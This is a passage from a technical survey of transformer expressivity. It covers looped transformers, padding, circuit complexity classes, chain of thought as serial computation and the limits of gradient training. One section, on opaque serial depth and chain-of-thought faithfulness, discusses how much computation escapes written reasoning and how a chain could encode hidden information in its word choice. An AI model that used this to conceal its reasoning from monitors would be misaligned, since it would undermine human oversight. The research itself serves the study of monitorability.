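The first theorem states that for every regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise), there is a looped transformer that recognises it. This transformer repeats a block of eight layers, then applies nine final layers. For an input of 1,024 tokens, the block runs ten times, which gives a total of 89 layers.

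The blocks to be joined are one position apart in the first round, two in the second and four in the third, but the repeated layers can't have a different distance built in for each round. So each position carries a mark that shows whether it is active, and all of them start active. In each round, every active position joins its block to that of the previous active position. It then counts the active positions up to and including itself, and stays active if the count is even. With eight tokens, the active positions are 2, 4, 6 and 8 after one round, 4 and 8 after two, and only 8 after three.

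If the input length is not a power of two, a marker at the end collects the blocks that have no partner. For 13 tokens, it first collects token 13, then tokens 9 to 12, then tokens 1 to 8. The transformer must also erase old results by adding their negatives, because each layer adds to a position's vector instead of replacing it.

Most of the eight layers only compute whether a count is even. If each layer can have its own weights, those weights can encode the distances, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

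### Finding paths in a graph

The second theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal concerns reachability, the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices has a path from one given vertex to another. The input is a table of n² entries that shows which vertices have an edge between them, followed by n³ blank tokens. These blank tokens, called padding, give the transformer more positions to work with.

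After ℓ rounds, the position for each pair (i, j) records whether a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. In the next round, each padding token takes one triple (i, k, j) and checks whether such paths lead from i to k and from k to j. The position for (i, j) then averages the results over all n midpoints k. The average is above zero exactly when a path of at most 2^(ℓ+1) edges leads from i to j. Each round takes two layers, and the whole construction takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

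For directed graphs, this problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with logarithmic memory if it can guess. Circuits in NC1 also have logarithmic depth, but they can't solve this problem unless NC1 equals NL. A transformer layer can do more than one level of such a circuit because it checks all n midpoints at once.

Transformers can also use wide vectors instead of padding. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study a simplified transformer whose vectors have entries for every vertex and double in length at each layer. With L layers, it can decide which vertices of an undirected graph are connected if no shortest path is longer than 3^L edges. Each layer triples the distance because queries, keys and values each contribute the distance covered by the previous layer. For non-negative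 weights, 3^L is the exact limit.

Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 vertices were almost perfect on new random graphs. They almost always failed on two separate chains of ten vertices, although the longest path there has nine edges, which is just within the reach of two layers (3² = 9). Ye and colleagues traced the failure to training graphs with paths beyond the models' reach, which encouraged the models to guess from the number of edges at each vertex. When they removed those graphs, the models learned the correct algorithm.

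In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) found a similar doubling in transformers that write out a search one vertex at a time. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model can look 1 + 2^(k − 3) edges ahead before choosing a branch, which is 129 edges for ten layers.

### Growing the width or the written steps instead

A transformer with a fixed number of layers remains in TC0 even if its width or number of padding tokens grows polynomially in n. So unless TC0 equals NC1, polynomial width can't make up for missing layers.

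Writing about log n intermediate tokens doesn't take a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC0. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) possible texts of c·log₂ n tokens, which is polynomial in n. A threshold circuit can check all of them in parallel and select the one that the transformer would write. For log₂ n tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the exponent is about 16, so the circuit is enormous, but its depth is constant. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer can therefore compute more by repeating a block log n times than by writing log n tokens.

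### Depth and solvable length in trained models

To test whether trained models follow the same relation, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated blocks, on permutations of five objects from the group A5. At every position, the model had to output the combined effect of all the permutations so far. They took n to be the last position at which the best run was at least 95% accurate.

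For models of width 512 with L = 6 to 24 layers, the fitted relation was

L = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8.

For six-layer models with widths w from 128 to 1,024, it was

n = 7.2·log₂ w − 41.7.

Solving the first equation for n gives n = 2^((L + 15.8)/4.8). For 24 layers, the exponent is about 8.29, so the model can handle about 313 permutations.

| Layers, at width 512 | Solvable length according to the fit |
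|---|---|
| 6 | 23 |
| 12 | 55 |
| 18 | 132 |
| 24 | 313 |

Adding 4.8 layers doubles the length, while doubling the width adds only about seven permutations to it. According to the second equation, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to match the 24-layer model.

The slope of 4.8 is close to the 4 layers per doubling in the construction with separate weights. But the trained models needed far fewer layers in total than that construction, which takes 41 layers for 313 permutations. They may have combined more than two permutations at a time, and they only had to reach 95% accuracy, while the construction is always correct.

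The equations are less reliable outside the range of the experiments. Each point is the best of a few runs, and the experiments cover only four widths. The theory also predicts only that the width must eventually grow faster than any polynomial, not that the growth is exponential.

Training on long sequences from the start failed. The models had to begin with two permutations, then move on to four, and so on, so the equations describe what depth made possible with this curriculum. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trained a fixed-depth transformer on permutations from S5, with random sequence lengths up to 16. The model solved only lengths up to six and performed at chance from length 12, even with eight times the training budget. The paper attributes this to the theoretical limits of fixed depth, but the TC0 limit does not imply failure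 at such short lengths.

Some trained models appear to combine updates in blocks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that language models trained on permutations learned one of two methods. In one, the model joins blocks of permutations in parallel across successive layers. In the other, the model works out in its early layers whether the overall permutation is even or odd, then joins blocks to determine which permutation it is.

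### Padding and larger circuit classes

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Without padding, TC0 is only known to be an upper bound on what these transformers can solve.

In the proof, the transformer evaluates sentences of first-order logic with majority. To check whether some b comes before some a, for example, it uses one padding token for each pair of positions (i, j). Each token looks up the symbols at its two positions and checks whether they are a b followed by an a. To evaluate "for some j", a head averages the results of the tokens with the same i and checks whether the average is above zero. For a majority, it checks whether the average is at least one half. A formula with k variables needs n^k padding tokens on an input of length n,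 so a formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens on an input of 1,000 tokens.

TC^d is defined like TC0, but the depth of the circuits can grow as (log n)^d. Transformers with polynomial padding that repeat a block on the order of (log n)^d times solve exactly the problems in TC^d. To solve such a problem, the transformer first constructs a description of a threshold circuit that solves it. A padded transformer with log n repetitions can do this because it can solve everything in NL, which is enough to construct the description. The transformer then evaluates the circuit, one level per repetition.

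Together, the classes TC^d for all d make up NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Unless NC equals P, repeating a transformer's layers log^d n times on inputs of length n is not enough, for any fixed d, to solve P-complete problems like Horn-clause satisfiability.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that these results depend little on the details of the model. They hold for both softmax and saturated attention, if the weights and the softmax temperature can depend on the input length. Extra width makes no difference once each position has on the order of log n bits in total. The number of bits per number does matter:

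| Repetitions of the block | Constant number of bits | O(log n) bits or more |
|---|---|---|
| constant | AC0 | TC0 |
| order of (log n)^d | AC^d | TC^d |

AC^d is TC^d without the threshold gates. AC^1 contains NL, so log n repetitions are enough to track five cards, even with constant precision.

*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) applies repetition and padding to context-free languages, the usual formal model of nested syntax. Its construction allows unlimited recursion, unlike that of Nandakumar and colleagues, which uses one block per level of nesting. It repeatedly cuts the parse tree into pieces of roughly equal size, so about log n rounds are enough even if the nesting is very deep.

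This method must handle phrases with a gap where another phrase was cut out. Four positions in the input describe such a phrase, and cutting it again requires two more, so the transformer uses on the order of n⁶ padding tokens. For 100 words, that is about a trillion. If every sentence has at most one parse, n³ padding tokens are enough, but the number of repetitions rises to the order of (log n)². In training experiments, repetition and padding often improved accuracy, by four to eight percentage points on some of the harder languages.

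### Looped transformers in practice

In practice, the number of repetitions in a trained looped transformer usually doesn't depend on the input length. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a four-layer block repeated eight times learned to follow eight hops through a permutation in every training run. An ordinary 32-layer transformer trained the same way never did, though it succeeded with a lower learning rate or with supervision of its intermediate layers. The looped model completed the hops in order over successive repetitions, which suggests a step-by-step method instead of doubling.

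Looping does not make state tracking easy to learn. *Rotate the Loop* (2026) trained looped transformers on S5 with a gradual curriculum like Merrill and Sabharwal's, and accuracy on the final permutation ranged from 53% for the standard design to 81% for an improved one. An alternative is to build the pairwise combination into the architecture. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) reports that such a model made very few errors when tracking permutations on sequences much longer than those in training.

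Repeating layers has had mixed effects in language models. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison between a 12-layer block run twice and 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems, 34.3 against 29.3, but was worse at predicting text.

### Fixed depth and bounded inputs

A looped transformer that runs its block a fixed number of times is an ordinary transformer in which some layers share their weights. The theorems on growing depth therefore also show how long an input a fixed number of layers can handle. For regular languages, L layers are enough whenever

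4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 ≤ L.

This allows 64 tokens with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, but those figures ignore the rounding up.) Both transformers are subject to the same TC0 ceiling, yet the deeper one can track five cards over an input about 4,000 times as long. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real context limit, and 77 layers would be enough for that. The ceiling therefore doesn't prevent a deep model from tracking state over its whole context, although it would need suitable weights and would have to use nearly all its layers for the task.

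For reachability, the amount of padding becomes a limit long before the number of layers does. In theory, 32 layers can handle a graph with 128 vertices, but the input would include about 2.1 million padding tokens.

Some problems need on the order of (log n)² rounds. According to *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026), log n is between 16 and 20 for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, while (log n)² is between 256 and 400. If each round takes at least one layer, a model with 80 or 100 layers cannot complete that many rounds in a single pass.

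## Chain of thought as extra serial computation

Repeating a block of layers adds depth within a single pass. A language model can also add depth by writing a token, appending it to its input and running all its layers again. The tokens it writes before its answer are its chain of thought.

Within one forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so nothing the last layer computes can reach the first. When the model writes a token, it computes the token at the top layer and reads it back in at the bottom on the next pass. A model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can therefore carry out up to (T + 1)·L layers of computation in sequence. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 80,080 layers. However, each token carries little information to the next pass, less than 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. Later passes can also read vectors from earlier passes,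 but only in layers above the one that produced the vector.

### Tracking five cards in writing

A model can write down the order of the cards after each of the eight instructions given earlier, where 0 moves the last card to the front and 1 moves the fourth card to the front.

| Pass | Order so far | Next instruction | Order written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCDE | 0 | EABCD |
| 2 | EABCD | 1 | CEABD |
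| 3 | CEABD | 0 | DCEAB |
| 4 | DCEAB | 0 | BDCEA |
| 5 | BDCEA | 1 | EBDCA |
| 6 | EBDCA | 1 | CEBDA |
| 7 | CEBDA | 1 | DCEBA |
| 8 | DCEBA | 0 | ADCEB |

The result is the same as when the transformer combined the instructions in pairs. Each pass only has to find one instruction and look up the new order in a table with 120 × 2 = 240 entries, so a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of instructions. But the passes have to run one after another, and a million instructions take a million passes, compared with 20 rounds of combining pairs.

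To find the right instruction, the model needs a count of the steps it has taken. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, encode this count with averages. At the kth instruction, the model computes the fraction 1/k by averaging a value that is 1 at a start marker and 0 elsewhere over the tokens before it. On the kth pass, it computes 1/k the same way from the tokens it has written. It then turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1), rescaled to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so the attention head attends to the matching instruction.

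### What each number of steps adds

The same method works for Turing machines, the standard model of a step-by-step computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved in one step. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on a tape, then finds the symbol there by attending to the most recent token that records a write at that position. So a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens.

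Merrill and Sabharwal also prove upper bounds. A program can simulate the transformer by storing only the written tokens and recomputing everything else, which takes memory of order t + log n. Alternatively, it can store all the vectors and finish in time of order n² + t², ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
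| order of log n | only problems in L |
| order of n | all regular languages, but only context-sensitive ones |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

Context-sensitive languages include every problem that a program can solve with memory proportional to n. Transformers that take a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps stay within TC0, which is a tighter bound than L.

With n² steps, transformers can search a directed graph one edge at a time to decide whether it has a path from one point to another. Nobody knows whether order n steps are enough to recognise all context-free languages. If they were, an algorithm could recognise these languages in roughly n² time, faster than the best known method, which takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

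These constructions assume saturated attention, numbers with O(log(n + t)) bits and a slightly more flexible layer normalisation than usual. They show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

The advantage over a single pass also depends on unproved assumptions such as TC0 ≠ P, but the advantage of more steps over fewer has been proved for n steps or more. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) showed that for any reasonable function r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve more problems with order r(n)^(1+ε) steps than with order r(n). For example, they can solve more with n^1.01 steps than with n. The proof starts from the theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems with more time. Combined with the simulations above, this theorem implies that transformers can solve more problems with r(n)⁹ steps than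 with r(n). If a smaller increase made no difference, then adding dummy symbols to the inputs would show that the next small increase made no difference either, and so on up to r(n)⁹, contradicting this result.

### One gate at a time

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the transformer simulate a circuit instead of a Turing machine. The position encoding for each written token specifies a gate and its two inputs. Attention fetches their values, the feedforward block computes the gate, and the model writes the resulting bit. For the parity circuit (x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂) with inputs 1 and 0, the model writes 1 for the OR, 0 for the inner AND, 1 for the NOT and 1 for the final AND. A circuit with T gates takes about T tokens, whatever its depth.

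The two results use different models of a transformer.

| | Turing machine simulation | Circuit simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per number | O(log(n + t)) | constant |
| Length of the vectors | constant | O(log n) |
| Weights and position encodings | the same for every input length | can differ for each length |
| One pass | within TC0 | within AC0 |
| Polynomially many steps | P | P/poly |

P/poly contains every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve. It has no uniformity condition, so it includes some undecidable problems. With constant precision, the benefit of written steps doesn't depend on any conjecture, because parity is outside AC0 but a circuit whose size is proportional to n can compute it.

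Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Models that wrote out the running result did well even with few layers. Models that answered in one pass mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. The one-pass models received the same intermediate results as training targets, so extra information in training does not alone explain the difference.

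### Why padding is different

The content of padding tokens is fixed in advance, so a transformer can process them all at the same time, which adds parallel computation but no serial depth.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) simulate circuits using padded transformers with vectors of length O(log n). A separate token represents each gate or wire, and two transformer layers compute one layer of gates. But padding can't replace layers at constant precision, because transformers with any fixed number of layers solve fewer problems than transformers with some larger fixed number, even if both have polynomial padding.

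Padding can still help in practice. In London and Kanade's experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with padding tokens but apparently not without them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) describes tasks that transformers learned to solve perfectly with filler tokens but could not solve without them. These tasks involve nested conditions, which padding lets a transformer check in parallel.

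### The ceiling of a task

The expressivity theorems show what some transformer can do with written steps, whereas He et al. ask what an already trained transformer can do without them. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can reach on randomly drawn inputs. Running a fixed transformer a constant number of times amounts to such a circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. A single pass can therefore reach a required accuracy only if the ceiling is at least that high.

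They prove three theorems from this, which hold regardless of how the model was trained:

- **Necessity:** If filler or any other text that doesn't depend on the chain replaces it, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- **Depth:** No shallow computation can closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model is right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 20%, the imitated chains must differ from the real ones by at least 0.7, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.
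- **Locality:** Once the chain is complete, a single pass can read the answer from the input and the chain, so any longer serial work must already be in the chain.

The paper's main test is multiplying elements of A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, the paper puts the accuracy ceiling for long inputs at the guessing rate, 1/60 or about 1.7%.

Four-layer transformers that learned to write the running product were perfectly accurate for up to 128 elements. They scored between 1.5% and 1.9% when filler, random tokens or a template replaced the chain. The pattern was similar after reinforcement learning. Models trained to answer without a chain could track about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

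The drop to chance agrees with the theorem for long inputs, but the theorem's limit can't explain it for short ones. The chain-trained models fell to chance even with eight elements, which four layers can handle in one pass, because they had not learned to answer without a chain. Training also seems to explain why models that wrote only some of the running products stayed at chance, at least when the written products were close enough together for one pass to get from one to the next.

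The results for existing language models need the same caution. He et al. described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest scored 62% on four elements and 29% on eight with its full chain of thought. With filler or no chain, no model scored above 3% at any length. The models did just as badly on two groups whose ceiling is 100%, so these scores show what the models had learned rather than what one pass could compute.

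They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models on mathematics benchmarks, whose ceilings are unknown. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. With only the first half of its chain, it solved 33% of the AIME problems, and that half already stated the answer for 38% of the problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. The models clearly relied on what they had written, but the experiments don't rule out that models with other weights could solve the same problems in one pass.

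### Measuring unwritten computation

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a number for how much serial computation a particular model can do between written tokens, which the theorems do not provide. They treat the process from prompt to answer as one large circuit and mark the points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Each gate combines at most two numbers, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps.

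Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, but any circuit for the model gives an upper bound. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. On T tokens, the bound for the largest is

11,322 + 20·log₂ T.

Going from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens adds only 140 steps of opaque depth. The increase can be much larger if a model feeds its internal vectors back into its first layer instead of writing tokens, because opaque depth then grows in proportion to the number of reasoning steps.

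The figure depends on what counts as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text and passes both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. The bound is 608,016 steps if the vectors are uninterpretable, which is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model, and 23,571 steps, or 1.1 times, if they are interpretable. Engels and colleagues found that the model did equally well when they reduced each vector to its eight most likely tokens, which supports the lower figure, although many of those tokens were hard to interpret.

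Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that anyone can apply before training. A token counts as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from human-readable data and no one has since changed the model to use it as another kind of data. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma has high opaque depth. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S tokens of context, the depth is about

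L·(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, this gives 6,880 steps. By their count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. A thousand steps of reasoning in vectors would multiply a model's depth by a thousand.

Companies don't publish these figures for their closed models. Sheffield and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a computation depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear.

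### What has to appear in the text

If a task takes more serial steps than a model's opaque depth allows, the model can solve it only by passing intermediate results through text. This supports the claim that sufficiently long reasoning must appear in the chain of thought if the architecture has no other route from its last layer back to its first.

A hard task does not necessarily need written steps. It may be difficult for people but easy in parallel, or the model may have memorised the answer. Even five-card tracking takes only about log n rounds. To show that a particular task needs text, one would have to prove that no shallow circuit of feasible size solves it, and such lower bounds are mostly beyond current proof methods. The allowance of several thousand steps is also large, although many of those steps only add up numbers within a layer.

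The bounds also don't show that the text is faithful, meaning that it gives the real reasons for the answer. In the card example, the model could replace the 120 orders with 120 unrelated words and the method would work equally well. A chain could also carry the necessary information in its choice of words while appearing to argue for something else. Under the rule that Sheffield and colleagues propose, a model's measured opaque depth stays the same even if ordinary training turns its chain into gibberish.

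## What gradient training finds

The theorems on depth show that suitable weights exist, but networks get their weights from gradient training. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the average error fastest. Training can find a function only if small changes measurably lower the error long before the network computes the whole function. For some functions that need depth, no such partial progress is possible at first, and adding layers doesn't help. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's finding that the number of linear regions hardly changes during training.

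### Fractals with coarse and fine detail

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this problem using fractals such as the Cantor set. The Cantor set comes from removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After n rounds, 2^n intervals are left. The network must label points in these intervals positive and points in the gaps negative, and half of the examples are positive.

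Deep networks suit this task because they can fold the copies of a smaller fractal on top of each other, as the tent network folds an interval. If no positive example lies too close to a gap, a ReLU network with 2n + 1 layers of 10 units can label every example correctly, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many units.

Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples are. If half of them lie in the first gap, a few hidden units can separate that gap from everything else and reach 75% accuracy. If all of them lie in the gaps from the last round, shallow networks can do little better than chance.

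In this harder case, the gradient can be exactly zero. With 50 rounds, a network with 101 layers of 100 units is more than large enough to label every example correctly. The intervals that remain after 49 rounds have a total length of about two billionths, so with at least 99% probability no unit of the randomly initialised network switches on or off inside any of them. The network is then linear on each interval. The positive and negative examples in an interval have equal total weight and the same centre, so a linear function has the same average on both. Any small change to the network's weights shifts both averages equally and leaves the loss unchanged.

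More generally, let P(j) be the accuracy of a classifier that recognises only the gaps from the first j rounds. Once j exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, no entry of the starting gradient for the weights is likely to exceed

5·(P(j) − ½).

When shallower networks do no better than chance on a Cantor distribution, a deep network therefore gets almost no gradient. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that the same holds for other distributions. Their theorem concerns the exact gradient at the start of training. Training on random samples would still move the weights, but they argue that the loss is too flat for these movements to find a solution. The 50-round example is also extreme, since its intervals are about 10⁻²⁴ long, too short for double-precision numbers to resolve.

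The effect also appears in much smaller fractals. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks with five hidden layers on five-level fractals in the plane, using 50,000 examples. The table gives the best accuracy among six widths.

| Fractal | Copies per level | Coarsest distribution | Finest distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 98% | 98% |
| two-dimensional Cantor set | 4 | 99% | 78% |
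| Pentaflake | 5 | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek fractal | 5 | 86% | 59% |

In the coarsest distribution for the Cantor set, each level has an equal share of the negative examples. Depth helped on this distribution, where networks with 200 units per layer went from 72% accuracy with one hidden layer to 99% with five. A network that scores 99% here must get most examples right at every level, so the same weights would also score above 90% on the finest distribution, but training on the finest distribution didn't find such weights.

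### Shallow approximation as a condition for learning

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of the conjecture. They showed that gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps unless three-layer networks can weakly approximate the target. Weak approximation means that some three-layer network has a lower loss than a network that always outputs 0, by at least one over a polynomial.

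The proof depends on how a small change to one weight affects the output. In a freshly initialised network, this effect varies smoothly with the input, and a wide enough three-layer network can approximate any function this smooth. If the target is almost uncorrelated with everything three-layer networks compute, it is also almost uncorrelated with the effect of any single weight. The gradient is then close to zero, so the weights stay near their starting values and the same argument applies to the next step.

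The theorem applies to Telgarsky's sawtooth, the best-known example of what depth can express. On its 2^n alternating labels, networks of polynomial width with at most √n layers can barely beat chance. Gradient descent from a standard starting point therefore can't learn these labels, even in a network with the n layers that are enough to compute them.

The theorem covers exact gradients, with or without added noise, but not gradients from random samples of the data. The deep network must have a differentiable activation, which excludes ReLU. The width allowed for the three-layer network grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the theorem is useful only for extremely steep targets with few inputs. Weak approximation is also only a necessary condition for learning. Malach and colleagues note that two-layer networks seem to do better than chance on Eldan and Shamir's radial functions,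 so the theorem doesn't rule out learning them. Whether deeper networks can learn them to high accuracy is an open question.

### Parity of an unknown set of bits

Gradients can be uninformative even for simple targets. Suppose each input is d random bits, and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of them. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) showed that the gradient contains almost no information about which bits are in the subset.

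Let p be the network's output, h the correct label (1 or −1), and g the rate at which p changes with one of the weights. For squared error, the gradient for that weight is

average of p·g − average of h·g.

Only the second term depends on the unknown subset. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they behave like perpendicular vectors. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all 2^d parity functions add up to at most the average of g². For a randomly chosen subset, the expected squared correlation is therefore at most

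(average of g²) / 2^d.

With 30 bits, the informative part of the gradient is typically at most about 1/33,000 the size of g. A gradient estimated from B examples has a relative error of about 1/√B, so detecting the informative part takes about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible inputs.

The bound holds for every architecture, so more layers don't help. In experiments, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to compute any of these parities. Training became slower as d increased, and at around 30 bits accuracy stayed at chance. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) proves a similar bound for any large collection of almost pairwise independent functions.

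This argument doesn't explain why Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed on the parity of all eight bits, because the subset there is fixed and the network doesn't have to discover it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Transformers have a further difficulty with parity, which *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes to parity's sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of single-bit flips that would change its answer, averaged over all inputs. For 101-bit inputs, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

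When one input bit flips, the output of an attention head that averages over n positions changes by only about 1/n. To change its answer, the transformer must amplify this difference with large weights or layer normalisation. Layer normalisation amplifies differences most when a vector's entries are nearly equal. To compute parity with fixed weights, the amplification must grow with input length. But a small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal, which reduces the amplification.

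Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer that computes parity is extremely fragile. If it outputs exactly 1 or −1 and its vectors are long compared with its number of layers, even a tiny random change to all its weights raises its mean squared error on long enough inputs to close to 1 or higher. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of exactly 1. Good weights for parity therefore occupy a sharp minimum, a very small region of low loss surrounded by high loss. The theorem gives no such bound for functions like majority, whose sensitivity grows more slowly than the input length.

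To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. They then added random noise to the weights of the models that had learned their function. For parity, the damage increased steadily with input length. For majority, the first bit and the average of the bits, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly increased. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness rose suddenly when the loss fell to zero.

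These models sometimes learned parity, so a sharp minimum doesn't make learning impossible. The theorem describes the shape of the loss rather than the path training takes through it. It also applies only to encoders, in the limit of long inputs. It makes the failures on eight bits less surprising but doesn't predict them.

The same theory helps explain how transformers generalise. Hahn and Rofin trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, labelled by a random function. Across all 1,024 inputs, the functions the models learned were less sensitive than the true function, and new models trained to reproduce the learned functions had flatter minima. A bias towards less sensitive functions helps models generalise only if the true function also has low sensitivity.

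Writing out intermediate results removes the problem. If the model writes the parity of the first i bits at step i, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded. In the experiments, sharpness remained low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

### Learning a hierarchy one layer at a time

Gradient training can exploit depth when every level of a problem has some correlation with the final label. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a family of artificial grammars. A label at the top of a tree turns into s symbols, each of those turns into s more, and L levels of this produce a string of s^L tokens. Every symbol has m possible replacements, chosen at random. The network must recover the label from the string.

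A convolutional network with L layers can learn this task from about m^L examples. Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues, who introduced the grammars, conjectured this from experiments and informal arguments, and it has since been proved. They also conjectured a figure of about m^(s^L) for shallow networks, which has not been proved. With ten replacements per symbol (m = 10), two symbols per replacement (s = 2) and four levels (L = 4), that is about 10,000 examples for the deep network and 10¹⁶ for a shallow one, ignoring smaller factors.

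The method relies on synonyms, groups of tokens that the same symbol can produce. Synonyms give the same probabilities for the final label. The bottom layer learns to predict those probabilities from one group of tokens, so its outputs for synonyms are nearly identical. The next layer can then treat synonyms as a single symbol and repeat the process one level higher, so the network can learn the intermediate symbols without needing labels for them.

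For random rules, the label probabilities of groups that are not synonyms differ by about m^(−l/2) at level l, counted from the top. An estimate from N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so telling the groups apart takes about m^l examples. The lowest level, l = L, accounts for most of the total number of examples needed.

Parity lacks these label probabilities. When a layer reads only some of the relevant bits, an odd and an even total remain equally likely, so the layer can learn nothing from the label.

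Ren and colleagues make several assumptions that help the network. Its architecture groups the tokens correctly from the start, each group can come from only one symbol, and groups that are not synonyms must differ noticeably in their label probabilities. Training also proceeds one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer applies fixed random features followed by adjustable weights, so training each layer is an ordinary regression problem. The theorem doesn't show that training all layers together would work as well.

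### Intermediate labels and a curriculum

When the final label gives too little information about the lower levels, additional labels can provide it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on sets of k images, each showing a slanted line. The label indicated whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. With only this label, the network learned much more slowly as k increased, and for large enough k it made no progress even with 20,000 training steps. When they also gave the network each line's direction, it learned much faster, and they needed to run only 2,500 steps.

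Training on easier versions of a task first (a curriculum) can have the same effect. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a task that alternates k hidden permutations of N items with k permutations given in the input. The model must find where an item ends up after all 2k permutations. If training provides only the final answers, any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses only approximate averages over the data needs at least N^(ck) examples, for some positive constant c.

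With a curriculum, a transformer with on the order of log k layers can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in N and k. The first stage uses one hidden permutation at a time, and each later stage doubles that number. Each layer learns to join two results from the layer below, as in pointer doubling. The stages follow the order in which the layers build up the answer, so each stage requires only one new step.

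### Rewarding only the final answer

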